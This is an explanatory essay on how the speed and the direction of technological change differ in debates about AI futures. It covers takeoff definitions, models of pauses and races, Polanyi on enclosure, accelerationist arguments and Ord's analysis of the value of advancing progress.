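# The speed and the direction of change in AI futures

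## What is the difference between the speed and the direction of change?

The speed of change is how much capability or social change happens per unit of time. The direction of change is which possible future it leads to, meaning which technologies exist, who controls them and which values they serve. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) involve both, and people often answer a question about one with a claim about the other. For example, someone who wants AI sooner may assume that fast and slow development lead to the same future, while someone who wants it later may assume that people will use the extra years well.

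Some terms recur in these arguments. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research, and the feedback itself is called recursive self-improvement. A transition could include an intelligence explosion, but it could also happen without one, for instance if shortages of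 chips or data held research back.

### The path and the pace

We can picture a civilisation as a point in a space whose axes include its technology, its wisdom and how well its members coordinate. The point moves over time, and its path is the civilisation's history. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord credits this picture to Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead. He adds in a footnote that anyone who uses it must choose whether to treat two histories as different when they follow the same path at different speeds or linger at different points along it.

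Suppose two civilisations both go from steam engines to AGI with the same laws and institutions at every step, but one takes 300 years and the other 600. They follow the same path at different speeds. Now suppose that both take 300 years, but one ends with AGI in the hands of a single government and the other with it spread among many. They follow different paths at the same speed. Some stretches of a path may be more dangerous than others, so two civilisations that take the same total time can face different risks if one spends longer in the dangerous stretches.

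What counts as a different path depends on what the axes of the graph measure. Some writers, including Bostrom, plot only technology against time, which conveniently shows stagnation or collapse. On such a graph a civilisation can only rise, fall or stay level, so every dispute about AI becomes one about how steep the line should be. Ord also prefers a single axis, but he uses it for the value of humanity's condition, to compare the worth of different changes to the future.

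### Four meanings of speed

People who say that AI is moving fast may be referring to when some advanced system will arrive. Forecasters call estimates of this date timelines. Other times, people may mean how long AI takes to get from one capability level to the next, which researchers call takeoff. Sarma and colleagues report that Bostrom defines takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, which is decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by its effect on the economy, whose output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year, which is still extremely rapid by historical standards.

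*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the use of "slow" for a smooth takeoff, meaning one without sudden jumps, because listeners take it to mean a long one. A smooth takeoff might well be quicker in calendar time than a sudden one, since AI systems that can do part of the research would already be speeding it up.

Even a single forecaster's estimate of how long takeoff will last depends on the chosen starting point. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) assumed that AGI comes by 2100 and gave about a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years, measured from AI that can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. When Davidson counted tasks in AI research instead, the chance fell to about 30 percent. The expected future was the same in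 both cases, but the second measurement starts earlier because Davidson thought AI research would be among the first work to be automated.

A third meaning is the rate of deployment, or how quickly people and firms put a capability to use once it exists. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves, from impact takeoff speed, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from measurable effects on society. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before the gains appeared in productivity across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no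 major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

The last meaning is the rate of change relative to institutions, or how much happens in the time a parliament takes to pass a law or a government takes to answer a rival. This rate can rise even if AI stands still and institutions work at the same speed as before. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. Both keep adding chips, so a country that cheats can advance faster the later it starts. If the trailing country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI. If it waited 24 months to cheat, it would need only 5.74 months. The leader's government would then have less than half as long to detect the cheating and respond, although neither country's AI had improved during the wait.

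### A late start and a fast climb

One of these speeds can rise while another falls. An example can be built from a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models progress from an AI that fully automates software engineering (the "Automated Coder") to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The main input is compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. The model assumes that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. More capable AI also speeds up research. At full speed, the laboratory gives half of its compute to capability research and completes the transition in 18 months. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgement rather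 than a measurement.

Suppose the laboratory reaches the Automated Coder and then stops capability research for a year. Its compute quadruples during the pause, so when capability research gets its usual half share again, it starts at twice the original speed. The length of the new climb to the top-expert system follows from Gan's equations. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, so the work in the original 18-month climb is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83. After the pause, the laboratory must do the same work from double the starting capacity, so the length T of the climb in months solves 2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83, which gives a little over 11 months. The top-expert system arrives about five months later than it would have without the pause, and the climb to it is much steeper.

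For comparison, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out what happens if the laboratory never pauses but halves its research share throughout. Under another policy, the laboratory pauses for a year and can then repeat the original 18-month climb, month for month, with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

| Policy, in months from the Automated Coder | Climb starts | Climb lasts | Top-expert AI arrives |
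|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Half the usual research share, no pause | 0 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| One-year pause, then the usual share | 12 | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| One-year pause, then an eighth of compute | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Halving the research share and pausing for a year lead to arrival dates for the final system that are about a month apart. The dates alone don't show that one climb lasts twice as long as the other.

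Deployment can also change independently of capability. The AI Futures Project's version of a pause gives all compute to customers. In Gan's scenario customers normally get 45 percent, so their compute would more than double just as capability stopped rising. Among institutions, a parliament might need 15 months to pass a law and start only when capability begins to climb. At full speed, it would vote when AI was about halfway up Gan's capability scale, because the second half of the scale takes only the last three months. After a one-year pause, it would vote when the climb was already over. If it started at the beginning of the pause instead, it would pass the law three months into the climb.

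The example assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate during a pause. If investors stopped building data centres once progress halted, progress after the pause would be slower, and the last two rows of the table would change.

### Three meanings of direction

Direction can mean the order in which technologies arrive. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* sets out a model in which a civilisation that discovered every possible technology at once would be safe, and only certain orderings are dangerous. For example, cheap and effective vaccines protect against bioterrorism if they exist before the weapon does, but the outcome is much worse if the weapon comes first.

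The direction of change can also mean who holds power. A society that defends against bioterrorism through strict state surveillance of laboratories gives its government far more control than one that relies on vaccines. With AI, the direction includes whether one company, one state or a great many people control the most capable systems, and whether anyone can remove those in control.

Finally, direction can mean the values that prevail, as shown by what the people in charge and the AI systems acting for them are trying to bring about. A dictator might gain control of technologies even if they were developed in a safe order. Or power might be widely shared, but most of the people who hold it might care nothing for animals or for people not yet born. These outcomes matter most if early choices become permanent, a possibility called lock-in.

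### Polanyi on the enclosures

The economic historian Karl Polanyi drew the distinction between speed and direction in *The Great Transformation* (1944), in a chapter on the enclosure of English farmland called "Habitation versus Improvement". Under the early Tudors, landlords hedged in open fields and commons and turned ploughland into pasture for sheep. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool supplied a cloth industry that came to employ many people. But enclosure also deprived poor families of their homes and their share of the common, and it emptied villages.

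From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown resisted this depopulation. Some landlords evaded the law by having their own servants sworn on to the juries, and others by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. Enclosure went on, and nineteenth-century historians judged the legislation futile. Polanyi disagreed, arguing that a measure that fails to stop a change may still slow it down, and that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". He added that the direction frequently does not depend on our will, while the rate may well do so.

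The rate of enclosure mattered because people who had lost their land needed time to find other work, such as weaving. In Polanyi's view, whether enclosure did net good or net harm depended on how fast it happened compared with how fast these people could adjust. This is speed relative to institutions, but the institutions are households and trades instead of parliaments.

Polanyi's evidence doesn't fully support the principle. He credits the Crown with sparing England grave damage, but also grants that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure, and the chapter has no estimate of how fast enclosure would have gone without them. Part of what he credits is relief for the victims, which helps people adjust but doesn't slow the change. He also wrote that the direction of change is *frequently* beyond our control, which leaves open whether this is true of AI.

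In a foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz applied the argument to Russia after communism, where the economy shrank by almost half during a rapid move to markets. Stiglitz blames the speed of the reforms. But part of his criticism is about their order, since they came before the government had built the legal institutions that markets need. Slower reforms in the same order might also have failed.

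### How speed and direction affect each other

Speed and direction are distinct, since one can imagine either changing while the other stays fixed. Policy can also treat them separately. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to safety controls and audits, but as Gan points out, the accord sets no limit on how fast they develop.

In practice, changing either the speed or the direction may well change the other. In Polanyi's case, the same shift from ploughland to pasture might have ruined the country instead of enriching it if it had happened faster, so the speed helped determine the outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar point about irreversible decisions, which people may make differently depending on when they make them. International limits on AI development, for example,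 could give humanity more time to deliberate.

The direction of change also affects its speed. In Gan's model, three laboratories racing for a commercial prize finish the climb in 18 months. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to serve their joint interest, the climb would take 69 months. Only control over the technology differs between the two cases. The figures are illustrative, but they show how the pace of change can depend on who holds power.

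Three groups of writers deal with these connections. Accelerationists think technological change should go faster, and many expect speed itself to improve the outcome. Researchers who study differential technological development ask whether societies can change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Researchers who study value lock-in ask how some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, could become fixed for a very long time, and whether the timing affects what gets fixed.

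## Why do accelerationists expect faster progress to bring better outcomes?

Accelerationists disagree about what faster technological change will bring. Some expect general prosperity and some expect the end of capitalism, while the philosopher who did most to shape the tradition promises no benefit to people. Any argument that faster change will be better needs a premise connecting the two, and accelerationists have used several: that technology has improved life so far, that markets steer it towards what people need, that nobody can stop it, or that progress is improvement by definition.

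### Land and the left accelerationists

The philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), finds the idea in an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx supported free trade because he thought it would push the conflict between workers and owners to an extreme and so hasten the revolution. In this version, faster change makes life worse at first, and the revolution then improves it.

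Land leaves out the revolution and describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit, in which each change causes more of the same. Commerce pays for industry, and industry gives commerce more to sell. According to Land, this process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He also thinks events now come so quickly that societies are running out of time to decide anything. Polanyi treated a similar shortage of time as a reason to slow change down, but Land takes it as a sign that slowing down is no longer possible. His account does not connect speed with human welfare, and he calls the process inherently nihilistic.

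Williams and Srnicek, in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* (2013), tried to claim acceleration for the left. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast but only within fixed limits, because companies develop what sells. As evidence they point to patent wars, gadgets only marginally better than the last ones, and John Maynard Keynes's unfulfilled 1930 forecast of a three-hour working day. They describe acceleration as "navigational", a search through possible societies that involves choosing a direction as well as moving fast.

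Williams and Srnicek's case that faster progress would be better depends on politics. They write that technology is necessary but never sufficient, and they want a central authority, controlled by the public, to plan the economy. Their evidence that such planning works is weak. They cite Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to manage the economy by computer, and Soviet experiments of the 1950s and 1960s. Both failed, which they blame on the political and technical constraints of the time. They also call it a wager that existing technology has untapped potential. Their argument gives a socialist some reason to want technology to develop in a different direction, but much less reason to want it to develop faster.

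Land replied that capitalism and technological acceleration are the same thing. He argued that anything that consistently feeds acceleration is capital, so a left-wing accelerationism could not last. This settles the dispute by definition, without showing that a planned economy would fail to innovate.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, puts AI at the centre of the argument for faster progress. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos launched it on Twitter in May 2022. Jezos was later revealed to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

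In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
2. Life, evolution and intelligence are cases of this tendency, because organisms that capture more energy can make more copies of themselves.
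3. States and companies are larger organisms, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to those that help civilisation grow.
4. The universe therefore favours bigger and smarter civilisations, and people should help to bring them about sooner.

For the first premise Jezos and bayeslord rely on work by the physicist Jeremy England and on theorems about entropy associated with Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In a simple form, the relevant result compares the probability that a system goes from state A to state B with the probability of the reverse:

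P(A→B) / P(B→A) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy that the change produces, in suitable units. A change that produces a lot of entropy therefore hardly ever runs backwards, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the e/acc premise compares two different futures, B and C, that both start from A. Dividing the equation for B by the equation for C gives:

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = e^(σB − σC) × P(B→A) / P(C→A)

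If B produces 10 units more entropy than C, the first factor alone would make B about 22,000 times as likely as C. That advantage disappears if the reverse of B is 22,000 times rarer than the reverse of C. Barriers also affect what happens and how soon. A pile of firewood can sit in a shed for decades even though burning it would produce a lot of entropy. Chemists call the study of these barriers kinetics, and they often deliberately slow reactions that release energy, because a fast one can explode.

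Even if the first three premises were true, the fourth would add a value judgement that doesn't follow from physics. A commenter on the original post illustrated this with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. A wildfire also turns free energy into entropy faster than the living forest does, but people don't consider the fire an improvement.

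Jezos and bayeslord come close to defining "better" as more intelligence and more energy use. They write in their post that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life and that intelligence must move to other materials to spread to the stars. On that definition, faster growth is better almost automatically, but a reader who wants human beings to survive has no reason to accept it. They do offer the reassurance that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. This assumes that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, and they give no evidence for that.

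### Markets as a steering mechanism

The same post contains another argument that doesn't depend on the will of the universe. Governments see only part of what happens in an economy and use simplified models to predict the effects of their rules. Information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top can damage everything below. A market lets many companies try different things at once, so it can adapt to a new technology without anyone needing to understand it fully.

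Jezos and bayeslord support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness in a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an industry consists of companies that grow by 10 percent a year, and the other half of companies that grow by 20 percent. Average growth is 15 percent and the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. As the faster companies take a larger share, average growth rises at first by about 0.25 percentage points a year. If every company grew by 15 percent, average growth would stay at 15 percent.

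Fitness in this theorem only means how quickly something multiplies. Skipping safety tests spreads through a market as quickly as making better medicines if both help companies grow equally fast. The theorem describes how fast a market moves towards whatever it rewards, so accelerationists still have to show that the market rewards what is good for people.

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because natural resources run into limits, and that productivity growth raises wages and creates new jobs. In passages reproduced by the investment firm Marcellus, he borrows Land's name for the combination of technology and markets, the "techno-capital machine", and says that it "spirals continuously upward". Land's version of the machine was indifferent to people, whereas Andreessen says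 his will bring them abundance. Jones (2023) reports in *Fortune* that Andreessen expects it to support 50 billion people or more.

Andreessen's evidence that faster progress brings better outcomes includes an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the economic value they create, and the rest of society gets the other 98 percent. The estimate is a good reason to think most inventions help people other than their inventors. Mother Jones quotes him drawing a much stronger conclusion, that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic".

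The estimate is an average over past inventions, so it can't show whether a particular technology benefits people other than the company selling it. Suppose a product creates benefits worth $100 million, of which the company keeps $2 million, but also does $150 million of damage to people who can't claim compensation. The company makes money and has a reason to continue, although everyone else is $52 million worse off overall. Whether a given technology is like this depends on the technology and on the law.

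Failure also helps markets improve. A bad product loses customers, its maker goes bankrupt, and competitors avoid the mistake. This only works if people can still change course afterward, which human extinction or a permanent dictatorship would prevent. Many e/acc supporters answer that the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, or that competition between many AI systems would contain it better than regulation could. The programmer Vitalik Buterin takes the danger more seriously and has proposed a variant of accelerationism that speeds up defensive technologies in particular.

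### The record since industrialisation

The best evidence for accelerationism is how much ordinary lives have improved since the industrial revolution. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty do. Life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years to more than 70. Average income, adjusted for prices, has grown more than tenfold. People who warned that new machines would ruin society were mostly wrong about the long run, and following their advice would have done great harm. If a treatment that saves a million lives a year arrives ten years late, ten million people die whom it could have saved. Nick Bostrom and Matthew Barnett have both developed arguments based on the harm that delay does to people who are already alive.

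This record puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to hold back an ordinary technology. But an argument for going faster needs a comparison between two worlds that acquired the same technology at different speeds, and the record only lets us compare a world that has little technology with one that has a lot. Sewers, vaccination campaigns and factory laws also contributed to the gains, and governments had a large part in all of them, so the record doesn't show what markets would have achieved without direction.

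The record is weaker still as evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of human extinction had been 0.3 percent in every year since 1826, humanity would have had about a 55 percent chance (0.997^200) of surviving the 200 years to 2026. Two centuries of survival are therefore unsurprising even at that level of risk, which would give a 26 percent chance of extinction over the next hundred years. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be around to study the record if the disaster had happened. We therefore can't conclude from the steady improvement in health and income that the risk was low, though this doesn't mean it was as high as 0.3 percent a year.

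An accelerationist might say that a sceptic can always call the next technology different, and that the case for progress has data while fears about AI depend on abstract arguments. This is a fair complaint, but what the data show depends on which cases we count. Technology has gone well on average for the people who controlled it, but much worse for many colonised and enslaved peoples, whose conquerors had better weapons and ships, and for the animals in factory farms. Earlier machines had no goals of their own, so the stronger party was always human. If AI systems come to outdo people at most intellectual work, the history of the weaker parties may be the more relevant one. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* that deeper understanding leads to technologies that give people ever more power both to improve the world and to damage it. Life could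 therefore have improved so far even as this danger grew. The statistician Nate Silver, who agrees with 84 percent of the statements in Andreessen's manifesto, objects to its accelerationism on existential risk from AI.

### Inevitability

When critics object that a natural process can still be bad, some e/acc supporters reply that there is no use in fighting the universe. The same idea appears in the movement's early manifesto, which claims that technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" (quoted in Santiago Cortés, *E/acc rising*) and warns that nobody can go back.

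In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith distinguishes whether progress will continue from whether it will do good. Someone could believe that progress is inevitable but will only benefit humanity under the right policies, or that progress needs the right policies to continue but will automatically do good if it does continue. Smith thinks that technology usually improves life for most people, though not always.

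The claim that advanced AI is inevitable also fits poorly with a campaign to speed it up. Such a campaign is pointless unless people can change when advanced AI arrives, and if they can hasten it, they can presumably also delay it.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines how people came to believe that AI is certain to transform the world. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams was already extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. More recently, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then leveling off, but that new technologies take over from old ones, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. The forecaster Theodore Modis replied that progress as a whole could be in the middle of one large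 S-curve.

Early data can't be used to tell exponential growth from an S-curve. A standard S-curve has the formula K / (1 + e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling, r sets how steep the curve is, and t is time measured from the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost equal to K × e^(rt), an exponential with no ceiling. Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming a ceiling. In 2005 Modis predicted that internet use would settle at around 72 percent of the population, and in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

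Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable must be certain that intelligence doesn't require biology, that people can recognise it when it appears, that long-run historical patterns will hold, and that growth will stay exponential. AI's progress since early 2025 has removed much of the doubt about whether machines can do difficult intellectual work. But that progress happened because companies and governments chose to spend enormous sums on it, so it doesn't show that the outcome was inevitable.

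Those choices depend partly on what the people making them believe. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed in 1993 that the advantage of having superintelligent machines first would drive people to do whatever it took to build them. Fisher and Severini add that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A laboratory that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless has little reason to wait, and its rivals then treat its haste as proof that they were right. In Gan's model, the racing laboratories likewise go several times faster than they would have if they had chosen a speed together.

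### Different changes under one name

If people can choose the pace and course of technology, we can ask whether they should make that choice for technology as a whole. The Consilience Project, which criticises the belief that technology determines the fate of civilisations, says that society "will need to impose some direction". David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risk, argued in 2025 that accelerationists and luddites (people who oppose new technology in general) both make a category error by treating the building of houses, power stations and transport links as the same sort of change as advancing the frontier of AI or synthetic biology. More housing has fairly predictable effects, while a frontier technology can change the rules under which people deal with each other.

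Manheim's worry about rules comes from game theory, where cooperation often depends on the players expecting to meet again. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both keep an agreement. A company that cheats earns 5 once, and after that both earn 1 a year. If there is always an 80 percent chance that they will still be dealing with each other the next year, keeping the agreement is worth 15 in total and cheating is worth 9. If rapid change cuts that chance to 40 percent, keeping the agreement is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so cheating becomes more profitable even though the companies are no less honest than before.

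Very rapid change is awkward for accelerationists who admire free markets, because markets need contracts that people expect to last. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel defends constant experiment and competition but also asks for enduring and enforceable commitments. Manheim agrees with much of her case against central control, but thinks very rapid change would undermine the commitments she relies on.

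The accelerationist can reply that nobody knows in advance which changes belong in which group. Manheim's own example of the car supports this. He argues that it helped bring about the counterculture of the 1950s and the sexual revolution by letting young people get out of their neighbours' sight. An official sorting inventions in 1900 would surely have seen the car only as a means of transport. If experts can't foresee effects like these, their attempts to choose a direction may do more harm than good.

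But people who can't predict where a technology leads also can't predict that getting there sooner will be good, so their uncertainty weakens the case for confident acceleration as much as the case for confident planning. Ruling out a few recognisable dangers takes much less foresight than picking the best future. A government can ban the development of biological weapons without forecasting what biology will look like in fifty years. Leaving the matter to the market also sets a direction. Alvin Toffler pointed out in *Future Shock* (1970) that a failure to plan imposes values on the future too. Manheim wants a collective decision about whether to build AI that is smarter than people, rather than better planners. He also wants a culture that admires building and is wary of the few technologies that could be catastrophic. He leaves open how people would make such a decision, which is the part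 an accelerationist is most likely to doubt.

People who want to slow technology down can make the opposite mistake of treating slower as safer by definition. A writer in e-flux (2025) says that the left accelerationists were right to question the technophobia of some on the left, but that the technophilia they replaced it with "was largely just an inversion". Slowing down can disappoint, as it did in Gan's model, where a pause made the later climb steeper. Slowing everything down equally also holds back protective technologies. A ten-year delay to a new bioweapon could save a great many lives, but the same delay to the vaccine against it could lead to many deaths.

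## How much is it worth to reach the same future sooner?

If progress in medicine, chip-making, law, morals and everything else jumped ahead by one year, the world of 2040 would arrive in 2039, and every later stage of history would also come a year early. Ord calls this an advancement, because humanity would follow the same path sooner. Whether it would be good depends on what eventually ends human history.

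### The area under the curve

To work out what an advancement is worth, Ord draws a graph of the value of humanity's condition per year. He leaves readers to decide what counts as value. A classical utilitarian would use the year's total happiness minus its suffering, while others might add knowledge, art or equality. The worth of the whole future is the area under the curve from today until humanity ends. A few numbers are enough for most of the results:

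- P is the value of the present year.
- F is the value of the final year.
- M is the average value per year between now and the end.
- T is the number of years left.

The whole future is therefore worth M × T, and a change to history is worth the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one. This calculation works only if we can add values and assign each piece of value to a time. Many theories of population ethics allow that, but a theory that judges the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not.

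### One year earlier

We can divide the area under the curve into three parts to see what a one-year advancement does. A is the strip under the next year. B is the rest, up to the date when humanity would have ended. C is the strip that would have come next if humanity had lasted one more year. Without the advancement, humanity gets A and B, but with it, humanity skips A and finishes B a year early.

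Suppose first that humanity's end has a fixed date, for instance because the sun burns out. Economists call such an end exogenous. Humanity can then spend the spare year on C, so it gets B + C instead of A + B. The change is worth C − A, or about (F − P) × d for an advancement of d years.

An endogenous end comes sooner if progress comes sooner. For example, a future weapon might destroy humanity soon after its invention. If people invent everything a year earlier, they also die out a year earlier and never reach C. They get only B, and the change is worth −A, or about −P × d.

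Suppose the present year is worth 1 and the final year 10, numbers made up to keep the arithmetic simple. A one-year advancement is then worth +9 if the end date stays fixed and −1 if the end also comes a year earlier. In the second case people enjoy every improvement sooner, but humanity has one year less in total. Ord points out that a full year's advancement might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year, so realistic advancements would be much smaller.

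Both kinds of end are plausible. The date of a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact doesn't depend on how fast civilisation develops, whereas nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy could come sooner in a world that develops sooner. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, a one-year advancement has an expected value of p × F − P. With the illustrative numbers, this is positive whenever p is above 10 percent. But F is the value of the final year alone, so if civilisation peaks and then declines until that year is worse than the present one, an advancement does harm even with a fixed end date.

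*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that we should act as if the end date is fixed. A civilisation that survives until some outside event destroys it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so such futures probably contain most of the value. The essay's main counterargument is that futures with a moving end might be more likely, perhaps 15 times as likely. In that case p, the probability of a fixed end, is 1/16, and the final year would have to be worth more than 16 times the present one for an advancement to be worthwhile. A large total value doesn't guarantee this, because a civilisation could accumulate it by living modestly for a very long time.

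### Speed-ups, gains and enhancements

An advancement gives humanity a head start that never grows. Ord compares it with three other idealised changes. A speed-up permanently raises the rate of progress, so that humanity is one year ahead after 100 years and ten years ahead after 1,000. A gain adds the same amount of value to every future year, as saving a species might if its existence is good in itself. An enhancement raises the value of every future year by the same proportion, which could happen if people adopted better moral values and kept them.

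In the table's formulas, v(t) is the original curve. The last column uses the illustrative future above, with a one-year advancement, a 1 percent speed-up, a gain of 0.01 a year, a 1 percent enhancement and a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk.

| Change | New curve | Approximate worth | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years, fixed end | v(t + d) | (F − P) × d | +9 |
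| Advancement by d years, moving end | v(t + d) | −P × d | −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor s, fixed end | v(s × t) | (F − M) × (1 − 1/s) × T | +396 |
| Speed-up by a factor s, moving end | v(s × t) | −M × (1 − 1/s) × T | −594 |
| Gain of g a year | v(t) + g | g × T | +100 |
| Enhancement by a factor k | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × M × T | +600 |
| Extinction risk lower by r | same curve, more likely to happen | r × M × T | +60 |

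The last row assumes that extinction would happen soon and leave nothing of value. An additional 20 percent background risk of near-term extinction would shrink the other results by a fifth, since they matter only if humanity survives, but the 60 would stay the same.

The length of the future, T, appears in every formula except the two for advancements. If the future lasted 100,000 years instead of 10,000, the gain would be worth 1,000, the enhancement 6,000 and the cut in risk 600, but the advancement would still be worth 9 at most. In the original example, a one-year advancement with a fixed end is worth as much as cutting extinction risk by 0.015 percentage points. If the advancement raised the risk by more than that, it would do more harm than good.

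Advancements are worth more if value keeps growing exponentially. If value rises by 1 percent a year until a fixed end date, a one-year advancement makes every future year 1 percent better, just as an enhancement would. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially in recent centuries, but Ord doubts that value can grow this way over very long periods. He suggests that if humanity spread through space, value might instead grow with the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. Over a future of T years, the total value would then be proportional to T⁴/4 and the final year's value to T³, so a one-year advancement would increase the total by a fraction of about 4/T, or four parts in a billion if the future lasts a billion years.

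The larger entries in the table require a permanent change, which is hard to achieve because a change counts as permanent only if it wouldn't have happened later anyway. Most scientific discoveries fail this test, because someone else would have made them a few years later. So does the invention of farming, which happened independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever began it early may have given humanity a head start, but probably didn't change its long-run rate of progress. Extinction easily counts as permanent, since nobody can reverse it. Improvements to values may also count if they come just before those values become locked in.

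### Endless futures and impatience

Economists often model growth over an infinite future. In such a model, advancing progress by a year moves the whole growth curve a year earlier without losing a year at the end. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with the money of later ones. Each year's people receive the benefits that would have gone to people the following year, and no one goes without because there is no last year.

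Many models also give value less weight the later it comes, which economists call pure time preference. At a rate of 1 percent a year, something that happens in a thousand years counts for about 1/21,000 as much as it would today. The year lost at the end of a 10,000-year future then counts for practically nothing, and an advancement looks good even if it shortens history. Ord accepts discounting money, since money invested today can grow and future people may be richer, but he sees no good reason to care less about people because they live later. He cites research which found that people are roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits, even if they are impatient for their own.

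An accelerationist who accepts pure time preference could still argue for speed. But that argument would depend on giving little weight to the people who live near the end, which is very different from the usual claim that progress makes humanity as a whole better off.

In the paper for Forethought, Ord argues that the usual case for faster progress has a gap. The improvements since industrialisation don't close it, because a civilisation heading for an early end of its own making could have had exactly the same history so far. Ord does not conclude that progress is bad or try to say which kind of end is more likely. He describes himself as an optimist who would like someone to close the gap. That would take evidence about what is likely to end humanity, a subject rarely covered in economic writing on progress.

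### Astronomical waste

The largest possible benefits of speed come from settling other stars sooner. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by waiting. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that a machine built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that running a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Counting only biological people, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

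Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could plausibly change the date of settlement by years or decades. If the resources will last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of them, so lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years. Bostrom made an exception for the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, because they could die of old age while they wait. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, rejects Bostrom's argument as applied to AI.

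More recent cosmology strengthens the comparison. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that humanity could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the range of anything that leaves Earth, even at the speed of light.

| If humanity waits | It can no longer reach about |
|---|---|
| a million years | 1 galaxy in 5,000 |
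| ten million years | 1 in 500 |
| a hundred million years | 1 in 50 |
| a billion years | 1 in 5 |
| ten billion years | 4 in 5 |

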